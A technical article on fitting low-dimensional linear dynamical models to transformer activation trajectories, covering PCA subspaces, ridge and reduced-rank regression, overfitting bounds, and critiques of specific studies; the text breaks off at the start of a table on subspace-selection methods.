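# Low-dimensional subspace modelling of neural network activation trajectories

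## Activation trajectories and what it means to model their dynamics

Low-dimensional subspace modelling of activation trajectories is a family of methods for describing how a neural network's internal state changes as the network computes. A researcher records the state at many successive points, picks a few directions along which it moves, and fits a simple equation, usually a linear one, to the movement along them. The alternative is to fit the same kind of equation to every dimension of the state at once. Most of this work is on language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The aim is a description of how these models work that is short enough for a person to study and accurate enough to make predictions.

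### Activations and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers, which process the tokens of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector of D numbers, called its activation or hidden state. D is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) and 4,096 in the more recent Llama 3.1 8B.

A transformer layer does not replace this vector with a new one. It adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a sum of the old vector and two increments:

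$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \Delta_l^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_l^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which yields the probabilities for the next token.

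Combining the two increments gives $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) points out that this has the form of a step in Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, which repeatedly computes a velocity at the current position and moves by that amount. Layer number then corresponds to time, and the successive vectors trace a path through D-dimensional space. The analogy is loose because each layer has its own weights, so the law of motion changes from layer to layer.

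### Two kinds of trajectory

Activations change across layers and also as the text grows. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish vertical from horizontal trajectories. A vertical trajectory follows a single token through the layers in one forward pass (one run of the network over a text). A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state at a fixed layer as the text grows. A vertical trajectory has as many steps as the network has layers, while a horizontal one continues for as long as the model generates text.

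A horizontal trajectory need not include the state at every token. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer state only at the ends of sentences, arguing that changes between neighbouring tokens mostly reflect syntax and that the jumps between sentence ends are far larger. They collected about 9,800 trajectories from eight models working through reasoning tasks, with about 40,000 transitions in total, so the trajectories average only about four steps each.

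Results on one kind of trajectory transfer poorly to the other. Across layers, each state is a sum that includes the previous state, so neighbouring states are guaranteed some resemblance. From the end of one sentence to the end of the next, the new token starts from its own embedding (the vector the network looks up for that token) rather than from the earlier state, which affects it only through attention and the text written in between.

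### An exact computation and a fitted summary

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its next state exactly. The trouble is the length of the calculation: Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, put the work of a transformer layer at between a million and a billion individual operations. A fitted model replaces all of this with something like

$$h_{t+1} \approx A h_t + c,$$

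where A is a matrix and c a constant vector, both estimated from recorded trajectories. The properties of A are easy to examine. Its eigenvalues, for instance, give the rates at which the state grows, shrinks or turns along particular directions. But A is a summary in the sense in which a regression line is one. It describes the average behaviour of the network on the texts that went into the fit, and nothing in the network need correspond to it.

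Whatever the choice of A, the current state of one token does not in general determine the next. Jaca and colleagues write the true update as $H_{t+1} = F(H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the whole window of hidden states over the preceding tokens, and then narrow their analysis to the newest vector $h_t$. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which also tracks final-layer states across tokens, likewise acknowledges that the computation depends on the history, because attention conditions on all previous tokens. Two arguments could reach nearly the same vector at a full stop and continue differently, since attention can still draw on premises that differ several sentences back. Vertical trajectories have the same problem, because $f_l$ also depends on the states of other positions at layer l, which the short form above omits.

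For this reason researchers fit deterministic networks with equations that contain a noise term, $h_{t+1} = A h_t + c + \varepsilon_t$. Sarfati and colleagues, who work with vertical trajectories, stress in a footnote that these trajectories are completely deterministic. Their random term represents the gap between a linear extrapolation from one token's position and the result of processing the full prompt. It therefore combines the influence of other positions with the error from approximating the nonlinear $f_l$ by a linear map. Horizontal trajectories can also contain real randomness if the program samples each token from the model's probabilities. The size of the noise depends partly on how much of the state the researcher chooses to describe.

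### Projection, prediction and baselines

The usual way to describe the state in fewer dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean from a set of recorded activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the principal components, and the first k of them span a k-dimensional subspace. The variance explained by this subspace is the share of the activations' total squared distance from their mean that lies within it.

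To illustrate projection with D = 2 and k = 1, we can use the four activations (1.4, 5.2), (4.6, 2.8) and their negatives, which have mean zero and a squared length of 29 each. Their first principal component is the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting (1.4, 5.2) onto it gives the coordinate 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 5, or the point (3, 4) in the original space. Each activation keeps 25 of its 29 units of squared length, so one dimension explains 86% of the variance. But projecting (4.6, 2.8) also gives the coordinate 5, so two activations that were four units apart become the same point. If the network maps them to different activations at the next step, no model confined to this subspace can predict the difference.

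Once the subspace is fixed, or if the researcher keeps all D dimensions, the next job is to estimate A and c. Ordinary least squares picks the values that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_{A,c}\ \sum_t \|h_{t+1} - A h_t - c\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_F^2,$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of A and λ sets how heavily they count. The penalty steadies the estimate when data are scarce or the dimensions overlap. It also has a direction: it pulls A towards zero and so pulls the prediction towards a constant. Penalising A − I instead, with I the identity matrix, would pull the prediction towards "no change". Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their sentence-end states with the first kind of penalty, with λ = 1, and obtained an R² of about 0.51.

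That figure is a one-step R², the share of the variation in the next state that the model predicts from the current one:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|h_{t+1} - \hat h_{t+1}\|^2}{\sum_t \|h_{t+1} - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $\bar h$ is the mean state. Perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and anything less accurate than that scores below 0.

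A model can have a high R² without capturing any motion if the state barely moves between steps. Suppose states typically lie ten units from their mean and each step covers one unit. Predicting no change then gives an R² of 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. This prediction is the persistence baseline, and a fitted model has to outperform it before we can conclude that the model captures motion. In the same example, halving the baseline's squared error raises R² only from 0.99 to 0.995.

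*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) reports this comparison for a real network, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. It applies dynamic mode decomposition, which fits one linear map to pairs of successive states, to the model's layers. On five subjects from a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the map's average error was 0.190 of the length of the true next state, about 22% lower than persistence's error of 0.245. That improvement is much more modest than the 19% error alone suggests. The paper's "variance explained" is one minus the square of this relative error, so it measures error against the length of the state rather than its spread around the mean. Any large component that all the states share will therefore raise it.

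Finally, a model should be scored only on held-out trajectories, which are set aside before any fitting begins. The split has to keep each trajectory whole, because neighbouring steps within a trajectory resemble each other. Both the PCA and the regression have to be fitted without the held-out trajectories, because a subspace computed from test data already contains information about that data.

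### The origin in neuroscience

Neuroscientists built most of this toolkit to analyse recordings from many neurons at once. The Simons Foundation (2020) dates the proposal that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system to 1992, and adds that it was hard to test without recordings from whole populations of cells. In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and Krishna Shenoy used data from monkeys reaching with an arm to popularise a model in which the population's activity rotates during a movement. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, a critique of that work, gives the model's equation, in which the rate of change of the population vector equals a matrix times the vector. The matrix is restricted to a type that always moves the vector at right angles to itself. A fit under that restriction returns a rotation whatever the data look like, though how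 well the rotation fits can vary.

Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, give the general form of the model as a linear dynamical system, $x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)$. The vector x is the state of the population, typically a handful of numbers extracted from the firing of many neurons, and u is the input from the senses and other brain areas. A few numbers can describe the population because neurons fire in correlated patterns. According to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, in many brain areas and tasks, most of the variance in activity can be captured with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

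These models carry over naturally from neuroscience to transformers, but with two differences. First, a physiologist sees only a sample of the neurons and often none of the inputs, whereas a researcher with an open language model can record every coordinate at every layer and position, so using a small subspace is a choice rather than a limit of the recording. Second, the obvious counterpart of the input term Bu(t) in a transformer is what attention brings in from other positions. The plain equation $h_{t+1} \approx A h_t + c$ has no such term, so those inputs are treated as noise.

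### Measurements in the residual stream

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied the neuroscientists' approach to Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before attention and before the feed-forward part in each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 successive states of 4,096 numbers. They used passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a standard text corpus, as inputs and analysed only the last token of each. The trajectories are therefore vertical, and most samples contained 1,000 of them.

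They first looked at single coordinates. Across passages, a coordinate's values at successive points had a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation was stronger in later ones. The distance between successive states also grew, fastest in the last third of the network. When they plotted each coordinate against its rate of change, they found loops that averaged 10.74 turns over the 64 points, compared with roughly none after they shuffled the order of the layers. They compare these loops to unstable periodic orbits, which seems generous, since any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot. A loop traced by one coordinate also differs from the rotation of a whole population that the 2012 work described.

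They reduced the dimensions of the whole state in two ways. One was a "compressing autoencoder", a network that compresses each 4,096-number vector to two numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. In the space of those two numbers, the average trajectory curved at first and then straightened, with lengthening steps. The other was PCA on all passages and all 64 points pooled together. The autoencoder reconstructed the early layers less well, and the variance of those layers was spread over more principal components. Pooling may explain some of this. Activations grow in size through the network, and both methods minimise squared error, so the later layers have more influence on which directions are kept.

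In their most ambitious experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts ran the model on a single prompt and replaced the real activation at a chosen layer with each point from a grid, typically ten by ten, over the plane of the first two principal components. They then followed the state through the next 12 points on its trajectory. After substitution at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state came back towards its normal path fairly reliably. After substitution at layer 0 it often ended up far away, and at layer 31 the scatter was even worse. They interpret the recoveries as a sign of attractor-like dynamics, meaning that nearby states tend to return to a common path. The paper is inconsistent about where this happens, since its abstract and discussion place it in the lower layers, but in these results it appears mainly in the middle ones.

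The substitution also removes everything specific to the prompt outside the plane, because a grid point converted back to 4,096 dimensions has average values in the other 4,094 directions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. They also suggest that the low dimensionality they observed may be partly due to the easy task, and that complex reasoning could use more dimensions.

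### Full space or subspace

None of these measurements required an equation for the next state. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) could likewise compute the lengths and turning angles of layer trajectories in all D dimensions and use PCA only for plots, because lengths and angles have no parameters to estimate. Fitting an equation for the next state means estimating many parameters, about 16.8 million for the matrix A alone when D = 4,096.

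A subspace fit cuts this down by letting the learned part act in k dimensions only:

$$h_{t+1} \approx h_t + V_k\,(M V_k^\top h_t + b)$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the k chosen directions, M is a k × k matrix, and b is a vector of k numbers. The model predicts no change outside these directions. Carson and Reisizadeh's full model switches between several rules of this form. They use k = 40, so each M has 1,600 entries. They justify the reduction mainly on practical grounds, and the 40 dimensions capture about half of the variance in the sentence-end states.

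Variance alone doesn't show whether the other half matters. Shenoy and Kao note that brain areas may communicate along directions of low variance. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, give an example from a network model fitted to recordings of 7,884 neurons in the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. Pushing the model's activity along the direction that best encoded the choice had little effect on the outcome, but pushing it along certain other directions, each with only 1–4% of the variance, reversed the decision. A subspace chosen for its variance could leave out such a direction, while a fit in the full space would keep it among thousands of others but might still estimate its effect badly.

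## How fitting in the full space overfits and what a subspace leaves out

To simulate trajectories or calculate their probability, a researcher needs a noise covariance matrix as well as the matrix A and the constant c. The covariance matrix gives the size of the errors in each dimension and the correlations between them. In D dimensions, A has D² entries, and the covariance matrix has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries because it is symmetric. For Gemma 2B, which has a width of D = 2,048, that is 4.2 million entries in A and 2.1 million in the covariance matrix. For Llama 2 70B, with D = 8,192, it is 67.1 million and 33.6 million. In a subspace of k = 40 dimensions, it is 1,600 and 820.

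These totals exaggerate the problem for prediction. Each transition supplies D numbers to fit, and least squares treats each row of A as a separate regression of one coordinate of the next state on the D coordinates of the current one. The relevant comparison is therefore between the number of transitions n and D, not D². Estimating A itself takes more data, so a fit can predict well while many entries of A are still mostly noise. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) notes that n must grow at least as fast as D² for the total squared error across the entries to be small, which means millions of transitions at D = 2,048.

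### The excess error of least squares

For Gaussian inputs there is an exact formula for how much error comes from estimating the coefficients. It is a classical result, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof as part of a study of models that score candidate answers. Suppose that one output depends linearly on p inputs, plus noise of variance σ². Let X be the table of n training inputs, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Given X, the errors in the least-squares coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. On a new input, these errors add an average of σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹) to the squared prediction error, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over Gaussian samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), so Σ cancels and leaves

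$$\text{excess error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

Because Σ cancels, a direction with almost no variance adds as much estimation error as the one with the most variance. This is the main statistical argument for dropping low-variance directions.

With n = 10,000 training examples, the excess error of least squares on new data is 0.004 times the noise variance for 40 inputs, 0.26 times for 2,048 and 4.5 times for 8,192. If the best possible linear rule would score an R² of 0.60 in each case, least squares would score about 0.60, 0.50 and −1.2. Its error on the training data is too low, on average 1 − p/n times the noise variance, where p is the number of inputs.

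| Inputs | Excess error ÷ noise variance | R² on training data | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 4.5 | 0.93 | −1.21 |

The largest model fits the training data best, but on new data it does much worse than always predicting the mean. Fitting 8,192 coefficients per coordinate to 10,000 transitions leaves only 1,808 degrees of freedom for the errors, so the estimated noise variance is exactly zero in at least 6,384 directions. This makes the noise covariance unusable, because the model would assign zero likelihood to almost any new transition.

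A sample of 10,000 is realistic for this kind of work. Carson and Reisizadeh collected 40,000 transitions, which would give each of their four regimes 10,000 if divided evenly. Those transitions also come from eight language models, whose activations do not share coordinates. A full-space fit to a single model would have about 5,000 transitions on average. With D = 8,192, infinitely many matrices would fit that training data perfectly.

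Real activations are not Gaussian, but Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²p/(n − p + 1), which is nearly the Gaussian value. Heavy-tailed distributions can be much worse. In a simulation with five inputs, Sudjianto and Burakov found that a heavy-tailed distribution raised the excess error 35% above the formula with 12 samples and 7% above it with 95. Mourtada's bound applies to guarantees that hold however large the true coefficients are. But methods that assume most coefficients are small, such as ridge regression and projection, can do better when the assumption is right.

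### Correlated steps

The formula assumes independent transitions, but steps from the same trajectory resemble each other, so each additional step tends to add less new information than a step from a new trajectory. The simplest correction is to divide n by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the state is nearly independent of where it started. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) describes this as deflating the sample size. When neighbouring steps have correlation ρ and the correlation decays geometrically, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) uses an effective sample size of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.8, 10,000 steps count as only 1,111, fewer than the 2,048 coefficients in each row of A.

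This allowance is too pessimistic when the system really is linear. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Without Mixing* that least squares on a single trajectory of a linear system does nearly as well as any method can, and that less stable systems are easier to estimate even though they mix more slowly. In the one-dimensional system x′ = ax + ε, the variance of the state, σ²/(1 − a²), grows as a approaches 1, and the wider spread of inputs makes the slope easier to estimate. The variance of the estimated slope is roughly (1 − a²)/n, so the excess prediction error, which is the product of the two variances, is roughly σ²/n whatever the value of a.

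That result assumes that the linear rule is correct and that the noise cannot be predicted from earlier steps. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023) drop both assumptions in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*. In their analysis, the error depends on the sum of the products of noise and input over long stretches of the trajectory. If these products tend to keep the same sign from one step to the next, they do not average out and the error grows. Their bound on the error applies only to trajectories long enough to split into nearly independent blocks, with the number of blocks at least some multiple of the number of inputs.

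Activations probably violate both assumptions. The noise in a fitted model includes the influence of earlier text through attention, and most of that text remains at the next step, so the errors within a trajectory should resemble each other. Because the network is nonlinear, the errors also depend on the state, which changes gradually. In the worst case, the effective sample size is only the number of trajectories, as *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) derives from a generic argument. For Carson and Reisizadeh's data, the effective sample size would then be between 9,800, the number of trajectories, and 40,000, the number of transitions. If one model had produced all of them, the formula would give an excess error of 0.05 to 0.26 times the noise variance at D = 2,048, and of 0.26 to 5.1 times at D = 8,192. The gap between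 the two counts is wider for trajectories across layers. Most of Fernando and Guitchounts's samples contained 64,000 states but came from only 1,000 passages.

A single long trajectory may also miss some of the states that the fitted model is supposed to describe. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) compares estimators trained on one trajectory with estimators trained on independent samples, using 100 to 10,000 observations of a simulated one-dimensional process. When the states clustered around two separate values, the single-trajectory estimators performed worse and could stay biased towards the more common cluster for a long time. The same problem would arise with a language model that spends whole answers in one style of reasoning, so many short trajectories are safer than a few long ones.

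### What a low-variance direction can do

A subspace fit avoids most of this estimation error, but it may leave out something that the dynamics depend on. Consider a state with two coordinates, x and y, where

$$x' = 0.5x + 10y$$

and y takes a new, independent value at every step, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The term 10y has variance 1, so x settles at a variance of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, while the variance of y is 0.01. The two are uncorrelated, which makes x the first principal component, and it explains 1.33/1.34 = 99.3% of the variance. By the usual standard for PCA, dropping y would be an easy decision. But x and y together predict the next x perfectly, whereas x alone leaves the whole of 10y unexplained. R² falls from 1 to 1 − 1/1.33 = 0.25.

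More data can't fix this, because the best possible rule based on x alone has an R² of 0.25. A longer history of x doesn't help either, since y is new at each step. If y changed slowly, earlier values of x would help, because two successive values are enough to work out what y was between them. When a discarded coordinate changes slowly, the next state of the remaining coordinates depends on several of their past states instead of one. *Manifold-adapted radial basis functions for reduced-order modelling of chaotic flows* (2026) makes this point about fluid simulations, where researchers routinely keep enough principal components to reach a chosen share of the variance, without checking whether those components determine their own future values.

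Fluid dynamics also has a real counterpart to the example. In *Optimizing Oblique Projections for Nonlinear Systems using Trajectories*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2021) simulated a jet of fluid with about 100,000 state variables. Fifty principal components captured 99.6% of the variance, yet the predictions of a model confined to them diverged from the full simulation. They attribute the failure to the sensitivity of such flows to small disturbances. In a non-normal system, whose matrix has eigenvectors that are not at right angles to each other, a tiny disturbance can grow a great deal before it dies away, even if every eigenvalue indicates decay. The motor-cortex model of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, in which directions with 1–4% of the variance could reverse a decision, has a similar sensitivity.

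So the cost of dropping a direction depends both on its variance and on how strongly the future responds to it. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, turn this into a bound for Gaussian states. If P is the projection onto the kept directions, the best prediction from the projected state has a mean squared error of at most

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[W_g (I-P) W_x (I-P)^\top\right],$$

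where $W_x$ holds the average squares and products of the state's coordinates, and $W_g$ holds the same averages for the gradients of the future state with respect to the current one. In the example, the squared sensitivity of x′ to y is 10² = 100 and the variance of y is 0.01. Their product is 1, which is exactly the error that results from dropping y. For x the product is 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33. If only one coordinate could stay, y would be the better choice for predicting the next x, with an R² of 0.75, though it holds less than 1% of the variance.

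### When the trade pays

Sudjianto and Burakov also work out when a subspace wins despite what it misses. Let B be the variance of the predictable part of the output that the subspace cannot capture. With Gaussian inputs, a least-squares fit on r fixed directions has a lower expected error than one on all p inputs if and only if

$$B < \sigma^2\,\frac{p-r}{n-p-1}.$$

For r = 40 and 10,000 transitions, the subspace fit predicts better than the full fit as long as the signal it misses is less than 0.25 times the noise variance when p = 2,048, or 4.5 times when p = 8,192. With 100,000 transitions these limits drop to 0.02 and 0.09, so a subspace that suits a small study may be too small for a larger one. In the example with x and y, x′ has no noise (σ² = 0), so the full fit predicts better as soon as there are enough transitions to estimate it. Carson and Reisizadeh found that their projected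 model outperformed its full-space version, as the inequality would lead us to expect with so few transitions.

Nobody knows B for a language model in advance, and variance is a poor guide to it. The best reason to use PCA is that the dynamics may happen to follow the high-variance directions, but this reason no longer holds when all directions vary equally. For that case, *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) gives a bound under which keeping k of p dimensions can lose up to a fraction (p − k)/p of the signal. With 40 of 2,048 dimensions kept, the bound allows a loss of 98%.

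### Closure and leakage

There are systems for which projection loses nothing. Let z stand for the k kept coordinates and w for the others. A linear rule then splits into two equations:

$$z' = A_{zz}z + A_{zw}w, \qquad w' = A_{wz}z + A_{ww}w.$$

The subspace is closed under the dynamics if every state inside it leads to another state inside it, which means that $A_{wz} = 0$. If a trajectory starts in a closed subspace, w stays at zero and z alone determines the future. If it starts outside, predicting z exactly from z alone requires a further condition, such as $A_{zw} = 0$, so that w does not affect z. In the example, $A_{zw}$ is 10.

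Low-rank recurrent neural networks, which neuroscientists use as models of brain circuits, are an exact case. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, start from a linear network of N neurons whose connection matrix has rank one:

$$\dot{h} = -h + \tfrac{1}{N}\,u v^\top h + m\,x(t).$$

Here h is the activity of the neurons, x(t) is a single input signal, and u, v and m are fixed vectors of length N. The middle term always points along u, because vᵀh is just a number, and the input always pushes along m. The remaining term, −h, shrinks the activity without turning it. If the activity starts at zero, it can therefore never leave the plane that u and m span. Writing $h = \kappa_m m + \kappa_u u$ gives

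$$\dot\kappa_m = -\kappa_m + x(t), \qquad \dot\kappa_u = -\kappa_u + \tfrac{1}{N}(v^\top m)\,\kappa_m + \tfrac{1}{N}(v^\top u)\,\kappa_u,$$

two equations that replace N without any approximation. The starting point matters. Activity that began outside the plane would fade away, but until it did, it could still feed into $\kappa_u$ through vᵀh.

Even an exact reduction doesn't identify the network behind it. Ger and Barak built two networks with different connections but the same two-dimensional equations. Their activity and outputs were indistinguishable, even with noisy inputs, until further training.

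A transformer's design does not guarantee this kind of closure. Each layer has its own weights, which can write to the residual stream in very many directions. Attention also brings in input along many directions, whereas the rank-one network has only m input directions. Whether a subspace of a few dozen dimensions is nearly closed therefore has to be measured for each trained model.

Carson and Reisizadeh define leakage for this purpose. Let μ(h) be the drift, the expected change in the state when it is at h. The leakage of a k-dimensional subspace with directions $V_k$ is

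$$L_k = \sup_{h,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon,\;V_k^\top v=0}\ \frac{\|\mu(h+v)-\mu(h)\|}{\|\mu(h)\|}.$$

L_k is the most the drift can change, relative to its original size, when we shift any state by at most ε in a direction outside the subspace. Carson and Reisizadeh assume that L_k is much smaller than 1 for some k and some ε. They conclude that the drift approximately equals its own projection onto the subspace, which their model requires.

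The assumption is too weak because it doesn't specify ε. Any smooth drift barely changes over a short enough distance, so a small enough ε makes the leakage small for any subspace, even a random one, provided that the drift never comes close to zero. In the example, the drift at x = 1, y = 0 is −0.5 along x. Shifting y by 0.001 changes the drift by 2%, while shifting it by 0.1, its standard deviation, changes the drift by 200%. Only the second result is relevant to prediction, because y typically varies by about that much. Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 dimensions capture about half of the variance, so in their data the part of the state outside the subspace is typically about as large as the part inside.

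Their conclusion also doesn't follow from the assumption. Leakage measures whether the drift depends on what lies outside the subspace, not whether the drift points outside it. A constant drift at right angles to the subspace has zero leakage, but its projection onto the subspace is also zero, so the model would miss all of it.

In an appendix, Carson and Reisizadeh give an upper bound on leakage instead of measuring it. The bound is the sum of ρ_k, the largest fraction of the drift that lies outside the subspace, and a term for the shift of size ε. They put ρ_40 at about 0.50. But their formula is the square root of the discarded share of variance, which is 0.71 when that share is one half. The formula also describes an average over the data, whereas ρ_k is defined as a maximum. Neither 0.50 nor 0.71 is much smaller than 1. The assumption may still be roughly true, but testing it would require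 applying shifts of realistic size outside the subspace and recording how the kept coordinates respond at the next step.

### Ridge, principal-component and reduced-rank regression

Full space and subspace are the two ends of a range. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, show this by writing ridge regression in the coordinates of the principal components. If λ_j is the variance along component j, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient for that component by

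$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty per observation. A component with 99 times as much variance as λ keeps 99% of its coefficient, one whose variance equals λ keeps half, and one with a hundredth of that variance keeps 1%. Principal-component regression, which is PCA followed by least squares, multiplies by 1 above a threshold and by 0 below it. Ridge in the full space thus has a kind of subspace built in, with soft edges. The estimation error depends on the sum of the squared multipliers, not on D, so a ridge fit with millions of entries in A can behave as if it had only a few dozen inputs.

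How far this applies to a given study depends on λ. Carson and Reisizadeh used λ = 1 for their global linear fit, but they added the penalty to a sum over all transitions. If the fit used about 40,000 transitions, the penalty per transition was 0.000025, and it would have shrunk only directions with a variance near or below that value. The number of such directions among the 2,048 or more dimensions depends on the scale of the activations.

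Dhillon and colleagues also prove that if principal-component regression uses λ as its threshold, its expected excess error is at most four times that of ridge with penalty λ, when both are evaluated on the inputs used for fitting. Ridge's error, however, can exceed that of principal-component regression by any factor. In their counterexample, one strong direction carries all the signal and many weaker ones carry only noise. Ridge must either shrink the strong coefficient too much or let in noise from the weaker directions, whereas principal-component regression keeps the strong direction intact and drops the rest.

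This theorem does not justify choosing a subspace by variance explained, because it compares the two methods at the same λ. In the example with x and y, any λ high enough for principal-component regression to drop y also makes ridge shrink y's coefficient by more than half. With λ = 0.1, for instance, ridge keeps 9% of the coefficient and R² is 0.38, not much better than the 0.25 from dropping y. With λ = 0.01, ridge keeps half of it and R² rises to 0.81, but principal-component regression also keeps y at that λ.

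Both methods assess a direction by its variance. Reduced-rank regression instead keeps all D coordinates as inputs but requires A to have rank at most r, so the predictions depend on only r combinations of those coordinates. *Sharp Spectral Rates for Koopman Operator Learning* (2023) explains that reduced-rank regression minimises the prediction error among maps of a given rank, whereas principal-component regression does not. In the formulas in *Consistent Long-Term Forecasting of Ergodic Dynamical Systems* (2023), principal-component regression truncates the covariance of the current states, while reduced-rank regression first rescales the current states so that they vary about equally in all directions, then truncates their covariance with the next states.

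The two-coordinate example suits it perfectly. The matrix there is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one. Given enough data, reduced-rank regression with r = 1 finds the combination 0.5x + 10y and predicts the next x with an R² of 1. Principal-component regression, also limited to one dimension, scores 0.25.

Kostic, Maurer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamical Systems via Koopman Operator Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, argue for learning dynamics with reduced-rank regression, and treat dynamic mode decomposition and several of its variants as special cases of the same regression problem. In their numerical experiments, reduced-rank regression had the advantage both in forecasting and in splitting the motion into components that grow, decay or oscillate. They warn that in a non-normal system, a fitted map can predict the next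 state accurately and still have eigenvalues far from the true ones. Their error bound for individual components also gets looser as the rank increases, which is a reason to prefer small models besides saving parameters.

The drawback of reduced-rank regression is that it has more parameters to estimate than a subspace model whose directions are already fixed. A map of rank r has r(2D − r) free parameters, or about 162,000 for r = 40 and D = 2,048. That is far fewer than the 4.2 million in an unrestricted A, but about 100 times the 1,600 in a 40-dimensional model with fixed directions.

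### How a subspace model can overfit

The figure of 1,600 excludes the k(D − k) parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space, which is about 80,000 for k = 40 and D = 2,048. If the researcher chooses the subspace's directions to minimise prediction error, all of these parameters are fitted and can adapt to noise. Sudjianto and Burakov's formulas for a small subspace hold only if the directions are fixed before the data arrive.

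PCA is less prone to overfitting because it doesn't use prediction error to choose the subspace, but this protection is weaker for trajectory data. In ordinary regression, PCA uses only the inputs, whereas in a trajectory the output of one transition is the input of the next, so PCA on all recorded states also uses the outputs. In a small sample, the lower-variance components also partly reflect chance features of the recorded trajectories, so a model fitted along them can be more accurate on those trajectories than on new ones.

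The rank k is another source of overfitting. Each extra dimension adds a little estimation error, but trying many values of k and keeping the one with the best score does more harm, because that value usually wins partly by chance. Its score on the data used to select it is therefore too high, even if the researcher left those data out of the regression.

In a switching model, the number of parameters also grows with the number of regimes. Each new regime in a 40-dimensional model adds a 1,600-entry matrix, 40 offsets and 820 covariance entries, and leaves fewer transitions to fit each of the others. For their transfer tests, Carson and Reisizadeh fitted separate four-regime models, each to one language model's trajectories on one benchmark. If their 40,000 transitions were spread evenly over eight language models and seven benchmarks, each fit had about 700 transitions, or fewer than 180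 per regime. The excess error would then be about 40/(179 − 41) = 0.29 times the noise variance. That is slightly worse than the full 2,048-dimensional fit with 10,000 transitions, and the estimate leaves out the uncertainty about which transitions belong to which regime.

Carson and Reisizadeh used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, to help choose four regimes. Both score a model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is fixed in AIC and proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of data points, in BIC. Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, object that the fit term grows in proportion to n and eventually overwhelms either penalty, so more data lead to ever more complex models. This objection fails for BIC when one of the candidate models is exactly right, because extra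 parameters then improve the fit too little to offset the penalty. But no one expects activations to follow a mixture of Gaussian clusters exactly, so the objection holds here.

Carson and Reisizadeh applied the criteria to clusters of prediction errors in 40 dimensions, where each extra cluster adds 861 parameters: 40 for its centre, 820 for its covariance and one for its weight. With 40,000 transitions, BIC selects an extra cluster if it raises the likelihood of a typical transition by 12%, which is a small improvement for a 40-dimensional distribution. With 400,000 transitions, 1.4% is enough. If the errors formed a single cloud with heavy tails, several Gaussians would fit it better than one, so BIC could select extra clusters that would not be evidence of distinct phases of reasoning. Both criteria also treat correlated transitions as independent.

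## Choosing the subspace

The directions a subspace keeps limit how good the fit can be. There are several ways to choose them, and each optimises a different quantity.

| Method | What it optimises | Good for | Main weakness |
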